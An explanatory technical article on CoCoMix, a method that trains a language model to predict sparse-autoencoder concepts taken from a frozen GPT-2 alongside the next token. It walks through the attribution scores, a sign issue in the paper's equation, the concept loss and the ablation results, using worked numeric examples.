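# Training language models to predict sparse-autoencoder concepts alongside the next token

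## Next-token prediction, sparse autoencoders and the idea of predicting concepts

In ordinary pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict each of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. Concept prediction adds a second task, in which the model learns to predict features that a smaller, already trained model computes when it reads the same text. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called Continuous Concept Mixing, or CoCoMix. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a few active entries out of many thousands. CoCoMix also feeds the predicted features back into the new model so that its later layers can use them to predict the next token.

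### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The model computes a score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one: 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, respectively.

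Suppose the next word in the training text is "all". The loss at this position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, so −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the next word were "that", the loss would be −ln 0.08, or 2.53. The training procedure calculates how the average loss over a batch of text depends on each of the model's weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. At each position, the model predicts from the true preceding text, regardless of its earlier predictions. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

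Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, and lower is better. A model that gave the true token a probability of 0.44 at one position and 0.08 at the next has an average loss of (0.82 + 2.53) / 2 = 1.67 and a perplexity of about 5.3. A model that spread its probability evenly over five tokens at each position would have about the same perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin define perplexity as the inverse of the probability of the whole text, adjusted for its length, which gives the same number.

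Perplexity depends on how the software cuts text into tokens, so scores from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. Tack and colleagues use the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, for CoCoMix and all the models they compare it with, so those scores can be compared. In their tests, an ordinary model with 69 million parameters (the weights that training sets) scored 25.3 after training on 20 billion tokens of web text, and one with 1.38 billion parameters scored 14.3.

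### Layers and hidden states

The models here are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new version of that vector, also using the vectors of earlier tokens, and the model turns the last layer's output into scores for possible next tokens. The vector for one token position at a given layer is called its hidden state. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers and a hidden width of 768, so each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers.

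Tack and colleagues split GPT-2 into two functions at the chosen layer. The first computes the hidden state at that layer from the text, and the second computes the next-token probabilities from the hidden state. This lets them estimate how a change in the hidden state would affect the prediction. They use this estimate, the attribution score, to choose the concepts that the new model has to predict.

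Hidden states hold much more than a guess at the next word. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, cites a decade of work showing that simple linear functions can recover a word's part of speech, or which noun a pronoun refers to, from a model's vector for that word. Reading the vector's 768 numbers one at a time does not work, though, because a single number tends to respond to many unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. These mixed signals have to be separated before they can be read individually.

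### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate form. This form is often smaller than the input, which compresses it. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the intermediate form can be much larger than the input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero at once. Peng and colleagues reason that a whole body of text may span a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence contains only a few. A network that must describe each input with a few entries from a long list often learns entries that each stand for one recognisable concept.

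CoCoMix uses a TopK SAE, which enforces sparsity by simple counting. For a hidden state h, it computes:

c_pre = E(h)

c = TopK(c_pre)

ĥ = D(c)

The encoder E is a linear map. In the SAE that Tack and colleagues use, it takes the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 hidden state and returns 32,768, one for each entry, or latent. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D, another linear map, turns the result back into 768 numbers. Each entry has its own fixed direction in the space of hidden states, and the rebuilt state ĥ is the sum of 32 such directions, each multiplied by its entry's value. Training adjusts E and D to minimise the squared difference between the hidden state and the rebuilt state, ‖h − ĥ‖².

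For example, suppose a hidden state is (3.1, 3.9) and an SAE has four entries with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If the encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with each direction, the four values are 3.1, 3.9, 4.98 and 0.14. An SAE that may keep only one value keeps 4.98 and rebuilds the hidden state as (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of about 0.02. This single entry describes almost the whole vector, which would otherwise require both of the first two directions. The real SAE has nearly 43 times as many entries as the hidden state has numbers, and it keeps one entry in 1,024.

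The SAE comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) released a set of them for GPT-2 small. Most earlier SAEs achieved sparsity by penalizing the total size of the active entries, which shrinks every value towards zero and needs careful tuning. TopK needs no such penalty because it fixes the number of active entries in advance. Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead latents, which are entries that stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the entries in their tests died. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trained dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. With both changes, only 7% died in their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries.

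The copy is never perfect, and small errors can make the language model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states with the copies from that 16-million-entry SAE, the loss rose to the level of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On an easier and more common measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting the hidden state to zero, the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. Neither figure applies to the far smaller SAE for GPT-2, but any model that learns from SAE entries learns from an incomplete account of the hidden state.

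The quality tests in that paper also don't apply exactly to the SAE that CoCoMix uses. Gao and colleagues ran their GPT-2 experiments at layer 8, because they reasoned that a layer fairly near the end should contain many features without being specialised for next-token prediction. Tack and colleagues used an SAE from layer 6 for every size of model they trained. The training text, however, seems to be the same throughout. Neuronpedia's *2-MLP_32K-OAI*, a public listing of a sibling SAE from the same release, gives OpenWebText as its dataset. Tack and colleagues trained most of their models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they chose to match GPT-2's own training data.

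Tack and colleagues call every active entry of the SAE a "concept", even if no one can say what it stands for. Peng and colleagues instead define a feature as a number inside a network, a concept as a quality that one can describe in ordinary language, and an interpretable feature as one whose value tracks a single concept. To describe an entry, researchers collect the texts on which it takes high values and look for what they share, or have a language model do so. Early SAE work found entries for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Tack and colleagues describe entry 23843 of the GPT-2 SAE as related to website addresses. Their paper doesn't label most of the other 32,767 entries, and researchers still dispute how useful SAE features are in practice. From here on, "concept" means an SAE entry, whether or not it has a known meaning.

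### Why predict concepts at all

Tack and colleagues argue that many tokens are superficial, such as the function words "the" and "a". As a result, they say, a model that learns only from tokens needs a great deal of training to acquire high-level reasoning and conceptual understanding, and it does poorly on long-horizon tasks such as planning. On this view, the model learns abstract content slowly because that content affects training only indirectly, through its influence on the next word. If another model has already extracted some of that content, using it as an explicit training target should speed up learning.

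This is a hypothesis. The paper cites earlier work for it, but its experiments compare models on next-token prediction and question answering and do not test it directly. The loss function gives it some support, since every position counts equally in the average, so predicting "the" after "for" counts as much as predicting a novelist's surname.

However, next-token prediction alone does teach models abstract things. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers", whose last word a model can predict better if it has learned that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers. Another of their examples is "The square root of 4 is 2". A third, "The professor said that he", ends in a function word, and a model may learn from it to associate professors with men. That association is unwelcome, but it shows that a short, common word can carry a good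 deal of information about the world, so the share of function words in a text is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, 2026) tracked features through pretraining and reports results consistent with a two-stage account, in which statistical learning comes before feature learning. This fits the idea that a model learns surface regularities before concepts, but it does not show whether superficial tokens cause the delay or whether a direct target would shorten it. Even a clear gain from CoCoMix would not settle these questions, because the targets come from a model already trained on similar text, and the new model might benefit from that earlier training for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

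Other researchers have tried to go beyond predicting a single next token. Some train a model to predict several tokens at once. Others insert extra tokens before each prediction, either "thoughts" that the model generates or fixed pause tokens that serve only to give it more computation. Tack and colleagues group CoCoMix with this work and believe they are the first to use SAEs in pretraining.

### The scheme in five steps

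CoCoMix uses two models. The reference model is a pretrained GPT-2 whose weights stay frozen. The trained model is new and starts from scratch. For each token of the training text, CoCoMix does the following.

1. Extract concepts. GPT-2 reads the text, and the SAE turns its layer-6 hidden state into values for the 32,768 concepts.
2. Select some of them. The attribution score estimates how much each concept affects the probability that GPT-2 gives to the true next token, and the few concepts with the highest scores become the targets.
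3. Predict them. A linear layer in the trained model, the concept head, gives every concept a score computed from the trained model's own hidden state. A second loss, added to the usual next-token loss, pushes up the scores of the selected concepts.
4. Compress them. The trained model takes the concepts to which it has given the highest scores and combines them into one vector as wide as its own hidden state. Tack and colleagues call this a "continuous concept"; "concept vector" is a plainer name.
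5. Feed them back. The concept vector goes into the sequence as an extra position directly after its token, which is known as interleaving, and the remaining layers process tokens and concept vectors together.

Only training requires GPT-2 and the SAE. When the trained model generates text, it predicts concepts from its own hidden states and builds its own concept vectors.

Tack and colleagues, of Meta's FAIR laboratory, KAIST in South Korea and the University of California, San Diego, dated their preprint 13 February 2025 and released the code. The International Conference on Learning Representations published the paper as *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026). The two versions' abstracts are almost word for word the same, but they differ in the methods they list as consistently outperformed by CoCoMix. Both list next-token prediction and knowledge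 distillation (training a model to match another model's next-token probabilities), but only the 2025 abstract also lists pause tokens. The preprint compares CoCoMix with pause tokens on a 69-million-parameter model.

Both versions claim two benefits for the method. The first is that it needs less training data. The preprint reports that a CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters needed 21.5% fewer training tokens than an ordinary model to reach the same perplexity, a reduction of about 43 billion from 200 billion. Does that result hold up, and does the method still save computation once the extra positions are counted? The second is that people can inspect and control what the model writes. At every token, the model scores a list of numbered concepts before it produces the next word. Can a person tell from those scores what the model is about to write, and change the text by changing them?

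## Which concepts the model is asked to predict

At each token of the training text, CoCoMix uses only four of the SAE's 32,768 concepts as labels for the model to predict, so the choice of those four determines what the extra task teaches.

Tack and colleagues train the model to predict the four concepts with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how much each concept helped GPT-2 predict the token that actually came next. They also tried the simplest rule, which takes the four concepts with the highest activations (the values the SAE gives to concepts), but models trained with attribution did better.

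### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "tickets are sold on the" and the next word is "website". For simplicity, suppose only four concepts are active and two of them become labels. The concepts and numbers are invented.

| Concept | Activation | Slope | Attribution (activation × slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Past tense | 3.0 | −0.1 | −0.30 |
| Prices | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
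| Web address | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the log-probability of "website" (the natural logarithm of the probability GPT-2 gives the word) changes as a concept's activation rises and everything else stays the same. The web-address concept has an activation of 1.5 and a slope of 0.6, so raising its activation to 1.6 would add about 0.06 to the log-probability. Multiplying the slope by the whole activation estimates the concept's total contribution, which here is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90.

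The activation rule picks ticketing and past tense. The attribution rule picks web address and prices.

The attribution scores are easier to read as probabilities. Suppose GPT-2 gave "website" a probability of 0.20. Removing the web-address concept would lower the log-probability by an estimated 0.90, which multiplies the probability by about 0.41 and brings it down to 0.08. Without the ticketing concept, the probability would be 0.18. Without the past-tense concept, it would rise to 0.27, because that concept makes GPT-2 less likely to predict the right word.

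Ticketing summarizes the sentence fairly well, but it does little to help predict the word after "the". Tack and colleagues give this reason for not relying on activation. The active concepts represent the main features of the context, but may not show which of them matter for the true next token.

### How CoCoMix computes the score

Equation 1 of the paper defines the attribution scores for one token. Without its position subscripts, it reads:

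a = c_pre ⊙ ∇_c −log f(x_next | D(c), h_earlier)

Here a is a list of 32,768 scores, one per concept. As before, c_pre and c are the concept values before and after TopK, and D is the SAE's decoder. The hidden states of the earlier tokens are h_earlier, f is the part of GPT-2 above layer 6, and x_next is the true next token. The symbol ∇_c means the slope with respect to each entry of c, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The minus sign causes a problem, discussed below.

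For each token, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The SAE encodes and rebuilds GPT-2's layer-6 hidden state.
2. GPT-2's other six layers take the rebuilt state and compute the probability of the true next token.
3. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to find how the loss depends on each weight, finds how the result depends on each of the 768 numbers in the rebuilt state.
4. The dot product of those 768 slopes with a concept's decoder direction gives the slope for that concept.
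5. Each slope is multiplied by the concept's pre-activation value, and the four highest products become the labels.

Measuring a concept's contribution directly would require setting it to zero and running GPT-2's upper layers again. With 32 active concepts per token, that would take 640 billion extra runs for 20 billion training tokens, whereas a single backward pass gives the slopes for all the concepts.

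Each label is only the number that identifies a concept. After CoCoMix chooses the concepts "web address" and "prices", it discards their scores of 0.90 and 0.40, and both labels count equally in the concept loss. It takes exactly four labels at every token, however large or small the scores are.

### Concepts that TopK set to zero

Each concept's score is a slope taken from c times a value taken from c_pre. Tack and colleagues explain that they use c_pre to include concepts that TopK switched off. If they multiplied by c, every inactive concept would score zero, so any label with a positive score would come from the 32 active ones. With c_pre, all 32,768 concepts are candidates.

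The small SAE from the previous section shows the difference. Its hidden state was (3.1, 3.9), and its four directions had encoder values of 3.1, 3.9, 4.98 and 0.14, of which it kept only the third. Suppose the backward pass gives a slope of 0.2 for the first number of the hidden state and −0.1 for the second. The four concepts then have slopes of 0.2, −0.1, 0.04 and 0.22, and scores of 0.62, −0.39, 0.20 and 0.03. The first concept has by far the highest score, although TopK had set it to zero.

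The score estimates how much GPT-2 would lose without an active concept, or gain from switching on an inactive one. In the example, the active third concept already covers most of what the first would add, because their directions overlap. Switching on the first as well would push the rebuilt state far beyond the original.

Negative values can also turn unrelated concepts into labels. One developer's adaptation of OpenAI's SAE code on Hugging Face sets active values below zero to zero, so a concept's value in that SAE is never negative. The values in c_pre can be negative. An unrelated concept, say snow, might have a pre-activation value of −2.0 and a slope of −0.25 for "website". Multiplying these gives a score of 0.50, which is higher than the score for prices, so snow would become a label for a sentence about buying tickets. Tack and colleagues don't report how often inactive concepts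 become labels, or how many of those have negative values.

### What the linear estimate leaves out

Tack and colleagues describe the score as a "local linear approximation". It uses the slope at the concept's current value as if that slope stayed constant down to zero, although the real slope changes along the way.

Suppose GPT-2 is choosing between two words. The wrong one has a logit of 0, and the right one gets its entire logit of 5 from a single concept with a value of 5. The right word then has a probability of 0.993. Its log-probability can hardly rise any further, so the slope is only 0.0067 and the attribution score is 0.03. But removing the concept would lower the probability to 0.5 and the log-probability by 0.69, so the score understates the concept's effect by a factor of about 20.

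That error wouldn't change the labels in this case, because near-certainty shrinks every concept's slope by the same factor and CoCoMix uses only the order of the slopes. The order can be wrong because of the six layers in between, where one concept's effect can level off while another's is still growing. Overlap between concepts can also make the scores misleading. If either "web address" or "online shop" would be enough for GPT-2 to predict "website", removing just one of them changes little, so both can get low scores even though the prediction depends on having at least one.

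Averaging the slope over several values between zero and the current one would reduce the first kind of error, but each value needs its own backward pass. It is also unclear how much accuracy the method needs, because the labels have to be useful training targets, which is a weaker requirement than correctly explaining GPT-2's prediction. Tack and colleagues call the score a measure of "causal influence", but they don't check it against the effect of removing concepts.

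### The minus sign

The table gives slopes of the log-probability of the true token, so a positive score marks a concept that helped. Equation 1 has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so it gives the slope of the loss, and every score changes sign. Web address becomes −0.90, prices −0.40, ticketing −0.10 and past tense +0.30.

Tack and colleagues define the labels as the concepts with the top values of a. Read literally, this rule would rank past tense first, ticketing second and web address last. It would favour the concepts that did most to steer GPT-2 away from the right word, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

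The minus sign also appears in the paper's overview figure, and the text describes the method as multiplying the "loss gradient" by the input, so the sign isn't a one-off misprint. Most likely, the training code ranks concepts by how much they lower the loss, and the paper leaves out a change of sign. The code might instead rank concepts by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, so the labels would include both concepts that lower the loss and concepts that raise it. In the example, ranking by size would still put web address and prices first, but past tense would be a close third.

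The conference version seems to have the same problem. An unsigned summary of it on the site Papernotes gives the equation with the same minus sign, but with c in place of c_pre, which would rule out the inactive concepts. The summary is weak evidence on such a small detail, and it lists no public code for the project, although the preprint links to a repository.

The method's success doesn't settle the question either, because the trained model learns how to use the concepts it predicts, and it could learn to treat a concept that misled GPT-2 as a clue about which words to avoid. The steering results are a little more informative. When Tack and colleagues amplified the web-address concept in a trained model, it wrote web addresses, which is easier to explain if the label had marked places where that concept favoured the next token. But they used multipliers from −10 to 10 and don't state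 which one produced each example.

The published text doesn't make clear which sign the authors used in training. Determining that would require checking how the released code ranks the scores. The intended meaning is clear enough, so from here on a high attribution score means that a concept helped GPT-2 predict the true next token.

### Testing the two rules

To compare the rules, Tack and colleagues trained two CoCoMix models, each with 69 million parameters, on 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText. One learned to predict the concepts with the highest activations, and the other learned to predict those with the highest attribution scores. The attribution model reached the same perplexity on held-out text with 17.5% fewer training tokens. If they measured this against the activation model's final perplexity, as they did for their main result, that is about 3.5 billion fewer tokens.

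The 17.5% figure compares two forms of CoCoMix, unlike the 21.5% saving at the largest size. The plot for the 17.5% figure doesn't include an ordinary model, so it shows which rule is better but not whether activation labels help.

The 17.5% also comes from a single comparison at the smallest size, with one curve for each rule. Two runs of the same method can end at slightly different perplexities, and because the curves are nearly flat towards the end of training, a small difference in perplexity can look like a large difference in tokens needed. At this size and length of training, CoCoMix lowers perplexity by only 0.6 points, from 25.3 to 24.7. A second pair of runs would have shown how much of the 17.5% is noise.

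Even if the gap is real, its cause is uncertain. Tack and colleagues take it as evidence that attribution finds the important concepts, but the two kinds of label also use different information. GPT-2 computes the activations at a token from the text up to that token, so the trained model could work out the activation labels from the same text. The attribution score also depends on the next token. If the next word were "day" instead of "website", all the activations in the table would stay the same, but the slopes, and probably the labels, would change.

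The attribution labels therefore carry information about the answer to the main task, and the gain might come from that rather than from better identifying which concepts matter. Computing the slopes for GPT-2's own most likely next word could separate the two explanations. Those labels would still favour concepts that affect the prediction, but they would depend only on the earlier text. Tack and colleagues don't report such a test.

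They suggest trying other ways of choosing labels, such as leaving out unsafe concepts to make the trained model safer. This would be easy because choosing labels is a separate step. It would keep the extra task from teaching those concepts, but the model could still learn them from the text through next-token prediction.

### How far ahead the labels look

Each label concerns a single future token. In the overview figure, GPT-2 reads the tokens A, B and C, and the slope is computed from the loss on D alone. The labels at C therefore don't reflect a concept's effect on later tokens, even if it matters greatly for how the paragraph ends.

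The concepts themselves can still be broad. A concept for legal language or for an angry tone may stay active over a whole page, but it can become a label only where it makes the next token more likely. In the ticket example, web address is a label because "website" comes next, not because the writer goes on to describe the website for three more sentences. Other researchers have built targets that span several tokens. The limit to the next token also matters to anyone hoping to infer a model's longer-term intentions from its predicted concepts.

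Equation 1 counts only a concept's effect on GPT-2's prediction of the very next token. The concept's value at one token also influences predictions for later tokens, since each layer draws on the hidden states of earlier positions. Computing slopes for a long passage takes the least compute if the code adds up the losses at all positions and runs one backward pass, but this would mix the later effects into the score. The labels would then also depend on tokens further ahead, though only through the present concept's influence on those predictions. The method as the paper defines it is limited to the next token, but the code shares this limit only if it keeps the positions separate.

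Because the labels depend on the next word, which the trained model hasn't seen, the model can't always predict them correctly. Suppose that, in the training text, phrases like "tickets are sold on the" continue with "website" 60% of the time and with "day" 40% of the time. The labels are web address and prices when the next word is "website", and dates and prices when it is "day". The best the model can do is learn how often each concept is a label after such phrases, which is always for prices, 60% of the time for web address and 40% for dates. Its concept scores are therefore forecasts, like its next-token probabilities.

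### Why the labels don't give away the answer

The labels depend on the next token, but they don't reveal it to the model being trained, because the model doesn't use them to compute its predictions. Its concept scores at "the" depend only on the words up to and including "the". CoCoMix compares these scores with the labels afterwards, just as ordinary pretraining compares the model's predictions with the true next token.

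The concept vector could leak information about the next token, because it enters the sequence before the later layers predict that token. If CoCoMix built the vector from the true labels, the later layers would receive "web address" just before predicting "website". Training perplexity would be misleadingly low, and the model would come to rely on a hint that is unavailable when it generates new text, because computing the hint requires the next word.

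Tack and colleagues avoid this by building the concept vector from the concepts that the trained model itself predicts, both in training and in use. If the model wrongly predicts the concept "dates", that concept goes into the sequence and the later layers have to use it.

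## How predicted concepts are learned and fed back into the model

In the trained model, the concept head sits between the lower and upper layers. The lower layers compute a hidden state for each token, and the upper layers predict the next word from both the hidden states and the concept vectors.

### The architecture

Tack and colleagues based the trained models on GPT-2's design. They put the concept head after layer 4 in the smallest model and after layer 6 in the two larger ones.

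| Model size | Layers | Concept head after layer | Hidden width | Width of the ordinary model it competes with | Weights in the concept head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 8 | 4 | 512 | 624 | 16.8 million |
| 386 million | 24 | 6 | 1,024 | 1,072 | 33.6 million |
| 1.38 billion | 24 | 6 | 2,048 | 2,096 | 67.1 million |

The paper gives the largest width as 2,028, almost certainly a misprint. Each layer splits its width equally among 16 attention heads (the parallel units that draw on earlier tokens), and 2,028 isn't divisible by 16.

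The concept head has one weight for each pair of hidden-state dimension and concept, or 512 × 32,768 = 16.8 million weights in the smallest model. That is almost a quarter of the model's weights, but the share falls to about 5% in the largest model. To keep the comparison fair, Tack and colleagues widened the layers of the ordinary models until their parameter counts matched CoCoMix's.

These sizes count only the weights that the model uses for each token. The layer that builds the concept vector has as many weights as the concept head, but for each token the model uses only the small part that belongs to the highest-scoring concepts. The smallest model therefore stores about 17 million more weights than its name suggests.

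Placing the concept head earlier leaves more layers to use the concepts but fewer to predict them. Tack and colleagues don't report trying other positions, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

### Learning to predict the labels

The concept head M maps the hidden state h to one logit per concept, z = M(h). Equation 2 of the paper defines the concept loss for a token:

L_concept = (1/K) Σ CE(z, i), summed over the labels i

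K is the number of labels, four in CoCoMix. CE is the cross-entropy, calculated as in the next-token loss but with concepts in place of tokens, so CE(z, i) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of concept i.

Suppose there are only five concepts, and the labels at "the" are concepts 1 and 3. The concept head gives the logits (2.0, 0.5, 1.2, −1.0, 0.1).

| Concept | Logit | Probability | Target | Slope of the loss |
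|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (label) | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 (label) | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.50 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The cross-entropies of the two labels are 0.63 and 1.43, and the concept loss is their average, 1.03. CoCoMix multiplies this loss by 0.1 before adding it to the next-token loss, so it contributes about 0.10 to the total.

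The slope for each concept is its probability minus its target, and training moves the logits against the slope. The logit of concept 3 rises the most, while those of concepts 2, 4 and 5 fall. The logit of concept 1 also falls slightly, although it is a label, because its probability is already above its target of one half.

CoCoMix's loss averages the cross-entropies for four labels, which equals a single cross-entropy against a target that divides the probability equally among them. The best possible prediction matches that target by giving each label a probability of 0.25, so the loss can't fall below ln 4, or about 1.39. With two labels, the best prediction gives each 0.5, and the minimum is ln 2, or about 0.69. *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, from Nous Research, uses a loss of the same form to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

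This minimum doesn't affect training, because subtracting a constant from a loss leaves its gradients unchanged. It does matter when interpreting the results, since a concept loss of 1.39 is the lowest possible, and a concept that is always a label should get a probability of only 0.25.

In practice, the loss stays above the minimum because the labels depend on the next word. In the earlier example, where "website" follows 60% of the time and "day" 40%, the model's best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for prices, 0.3 for web address and 0.2 for dates. Each probability is half of how often that concept is a label.

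Since the probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of "web address" means lowering that of at least one other concept, even if both apply. A model could instead predict separately whether each concept is present. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with labels that record whether each known concept occurs in a chunk of text. Tack and colleagues don't compare their loss with this alternative.

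### Turning the scores into a vector

Equation 3 builds the concept vector ĉ from the logits:

ĉ = W TopK(z) + b

If TopK keeps the two largest logits in the example, the result is (2.0, 0, 1.2, 0, 0). W is a matrix with one column for each concept, each as long as the hidden state. The concept vector is the sum of the columns for the kept concepts, each multiplied by its concept's logit, plus a fixed vector b.

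To continue the example with a hidden state of only two numbers, suppose the column for concept 1 is (1, 0), the column for concept 3 is (0.5, 1), and b is (0.1, 0). The concept vector is then:

2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.5, 1) + (0.1, 0) = (2.7, 1.2)

The real model appears to keep 32 concepts. The paper doesn't state this, but its formula for the number of added weights includes 32 columns of W. Since there are only four labels, at least 28 of the concepts kept at each token are not labels. These can still be useful because, when either "website" or "day" might come next, a vector with 32 concepts can include those that go with both.

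W plays a role similar to the SAE's decoder, but the model learns W from scratch, and nothing in the equations ties its columns to GPT-2's directions for the same concepts beyond the shared numbering. For example, concept 23843, which relates to website addresses in GPT-2, gets its meaning in the trained model from the positions where it was a label.

The size of the logits also has different effects in Equations 2 and 3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all five would not change the probabilities or the concept loss. But TopK would then keep 12.0 and 11.2, and the concept vector would change from (2.7, 1.2) to (17.7, 11.2).

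Subtracting 3 from every logit would also leave the concept loss at 1.03, but the kept values would become −1.0 and −1.8, and the concept vector would be (−1.8, −1.8). The model would subtract the columns of its two most likely concepts. The unlikely concepts would be set to zero, which is higher than the values of the likely ones.

The concept loss can't prevent this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so its gradients with respect to the logits always sum to zero. The overall level of the logits depends on initialization and on the next-token loss, which depends on the concept vector. A logit of 2.0 therefore doesn't correspond to an SAE activation of 2.0. Tack and colleagues don't report the range of the logits in their trained models.

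They measured the length of each column of W in a 386-million-parameter model. About 5.8% of the columns, or some 1,900 concepts, had a length below 0.01. They take this as evidence that the model learned to ignore concepts that weren't useful.

Another explanation is that the concept head rarely or never ranked those concepts among its top 32. The next-token loss changes a concept's column only when TopK keeps that concept, but weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, still applies. With the learning rates and weight decay that Tack and colleagues used, an unused column would shrink by a factor of about 500 over 200 billion training tokens, but would only roughly halve over 20 billion. The paper doesn't state how long this model trained. Counting how often TopK kept each concept would distinguish between the explanations.

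### Putting the vector into the sequence

CoCoMix then interleaves the hidden states and the concept vectors:

h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂, …, h_t, ĉ_t

The five tokens of "tickets are sold on the" become ten positions, and the models' full context of 1,024 tokens becomes 2,048 positions. The lower layers process the original sequence. The longer one is processed by the layers above the concept head, of which there are four in the smallest model and 18 in the larger ones.

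The upper layers can draw on any earlier position. When they predict the word after "the", they have the hidden state and concept vector for "the", as well as the separate vectors for "tickets", "sold" and the other earlier words. The paper's formula places the concept vector after the token, but a later passage describes it as going in front. In either order, both are available before the model predicts the next word.

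The model computes the concept vector entirely from the hidden state, so the vector adds no information. If the vector helps, it does so by putting some of the hidden state's information into a form that later layers can use more easily, or by giving them an extra position in which to compute.

Equation 4 combines the two losses:

Σ [−log f(x_{t+1} | h_{≤t}, ĉ_{≤t}) + λ L_concept]

The sum is over the tokens of the text, and f is now the trained model's upper layers rather than GPT-2's. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of the true next token, given all the hidden states and concept vectors so far. The weight λ is 0.1.

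The weight λ makes the concept loss a small part of the total. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a next-token loss of about 10.8 over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and a concept loss of about 10.4 over the 32,768 concepts. Multiplying by λ reduces the concept loss to 1.04. After training on 20 billion tokens, the smallest CoCoMix model has a next-token loss of 3.2 (a perplexity of 24.7). The weighted concept loss can't be lower than 0.14, but the paper doesn't report its actual value. Tack and colleagues call λ tunable but give no results for other values.

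### Which loss trains which part

The two losses change different parts of the model.

| Part | Next-token loss | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers below the concept head | Yes | Yes |
| Concept head | Yes, for the kept concepts | Yes, for all concepts |
| W and b | Yes, for the kept concepts' columns and b | No |
| Layers above the concept head | Yes | No |
| GPT-2 and the SAE | No | No |

Gradients from the next-token loss reach the lower layers directly through the hidden states and indirectly through the concept vectors. On the indirect route, they pass through W to the logits that TopK kept, then through the concept head to the hidden state. The other logits get no gradient from this loss, because a small change to one of them doesn't affect the concept vector unless it moves that logit into the top 32.

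This reading assumes that the code follows the equations and doesn't block gradients between the two tasks. Tack and colleagues describe their method as "end-to-end", which supports this assumption.

The concept loss therefore trains the concept logits to predict the labels, while the next-token loss trains them to give the upper layers a useful vector. These two aims can conflict. In the example, concept 1 already has more probability than its target, but the weighted concept loss has a slope of only 0.003 for its logit. If a larger logit happened to help the upper layers predict the next word, a next-token slope of −0.01 would be enough to push it up anyway. The logits are then partly a prediction of GPT-2's concepts and partly whatever helps the upper layers.

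Blocking the next-token gradient before it reaches the concept head would avoid this conflict, but the logits would then no longer adapt to what the upper layers need. Blocking gradients is a common way to keep tasks separate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for example, restricts the gradients of two auxiliary losses so that they update only the part of the network that represents unlabeled concepts.

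That model also differs from CoCoMix in forcing every prediction to pass through its concepts. CoCoMix passes the hidden states to the upper layers along with the concept vectors, so those layers can rely on the hidden states and give the concept vectors little weight.

### Generating text

The trained model generates text by the same steps but without the labels, so it no longer requires GPT-2 or the SAE. It still requires the concept head and W, because the upper layers have learned to use concept vectors. It also keeps the extra position at each token, so generation takes more computation than in an ordinary model of the same width.

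### What each part contributes

Tack and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by training versions of the smallest model with some parts removed (an ablation). They trained each model on 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

| Version | Concept loss | Concept vector in the sequence | Parameters | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | No | No | 53 million | Highest or close to it |
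| Concept loss alone | Yes | No | 53 million | Modestly lower |
| Feeding back alone | No | Yes | 69 million | Little gain |
| Full CoCoMix | Yes | Yes | 69 million | Lowest |

The paper presents these results as curves without printed end values, so the last column gives only their approximate order.

With the concept loss alone, the model learns to predict the concepts but never uses the predictions. The loss can still help because it trains the lower layers to compute hidden states from which a linear layer can predict the concepts, and the upper layers receive those hidden states. The concept head isn't needed after training, which is why this version's parameter count is only 53 million.

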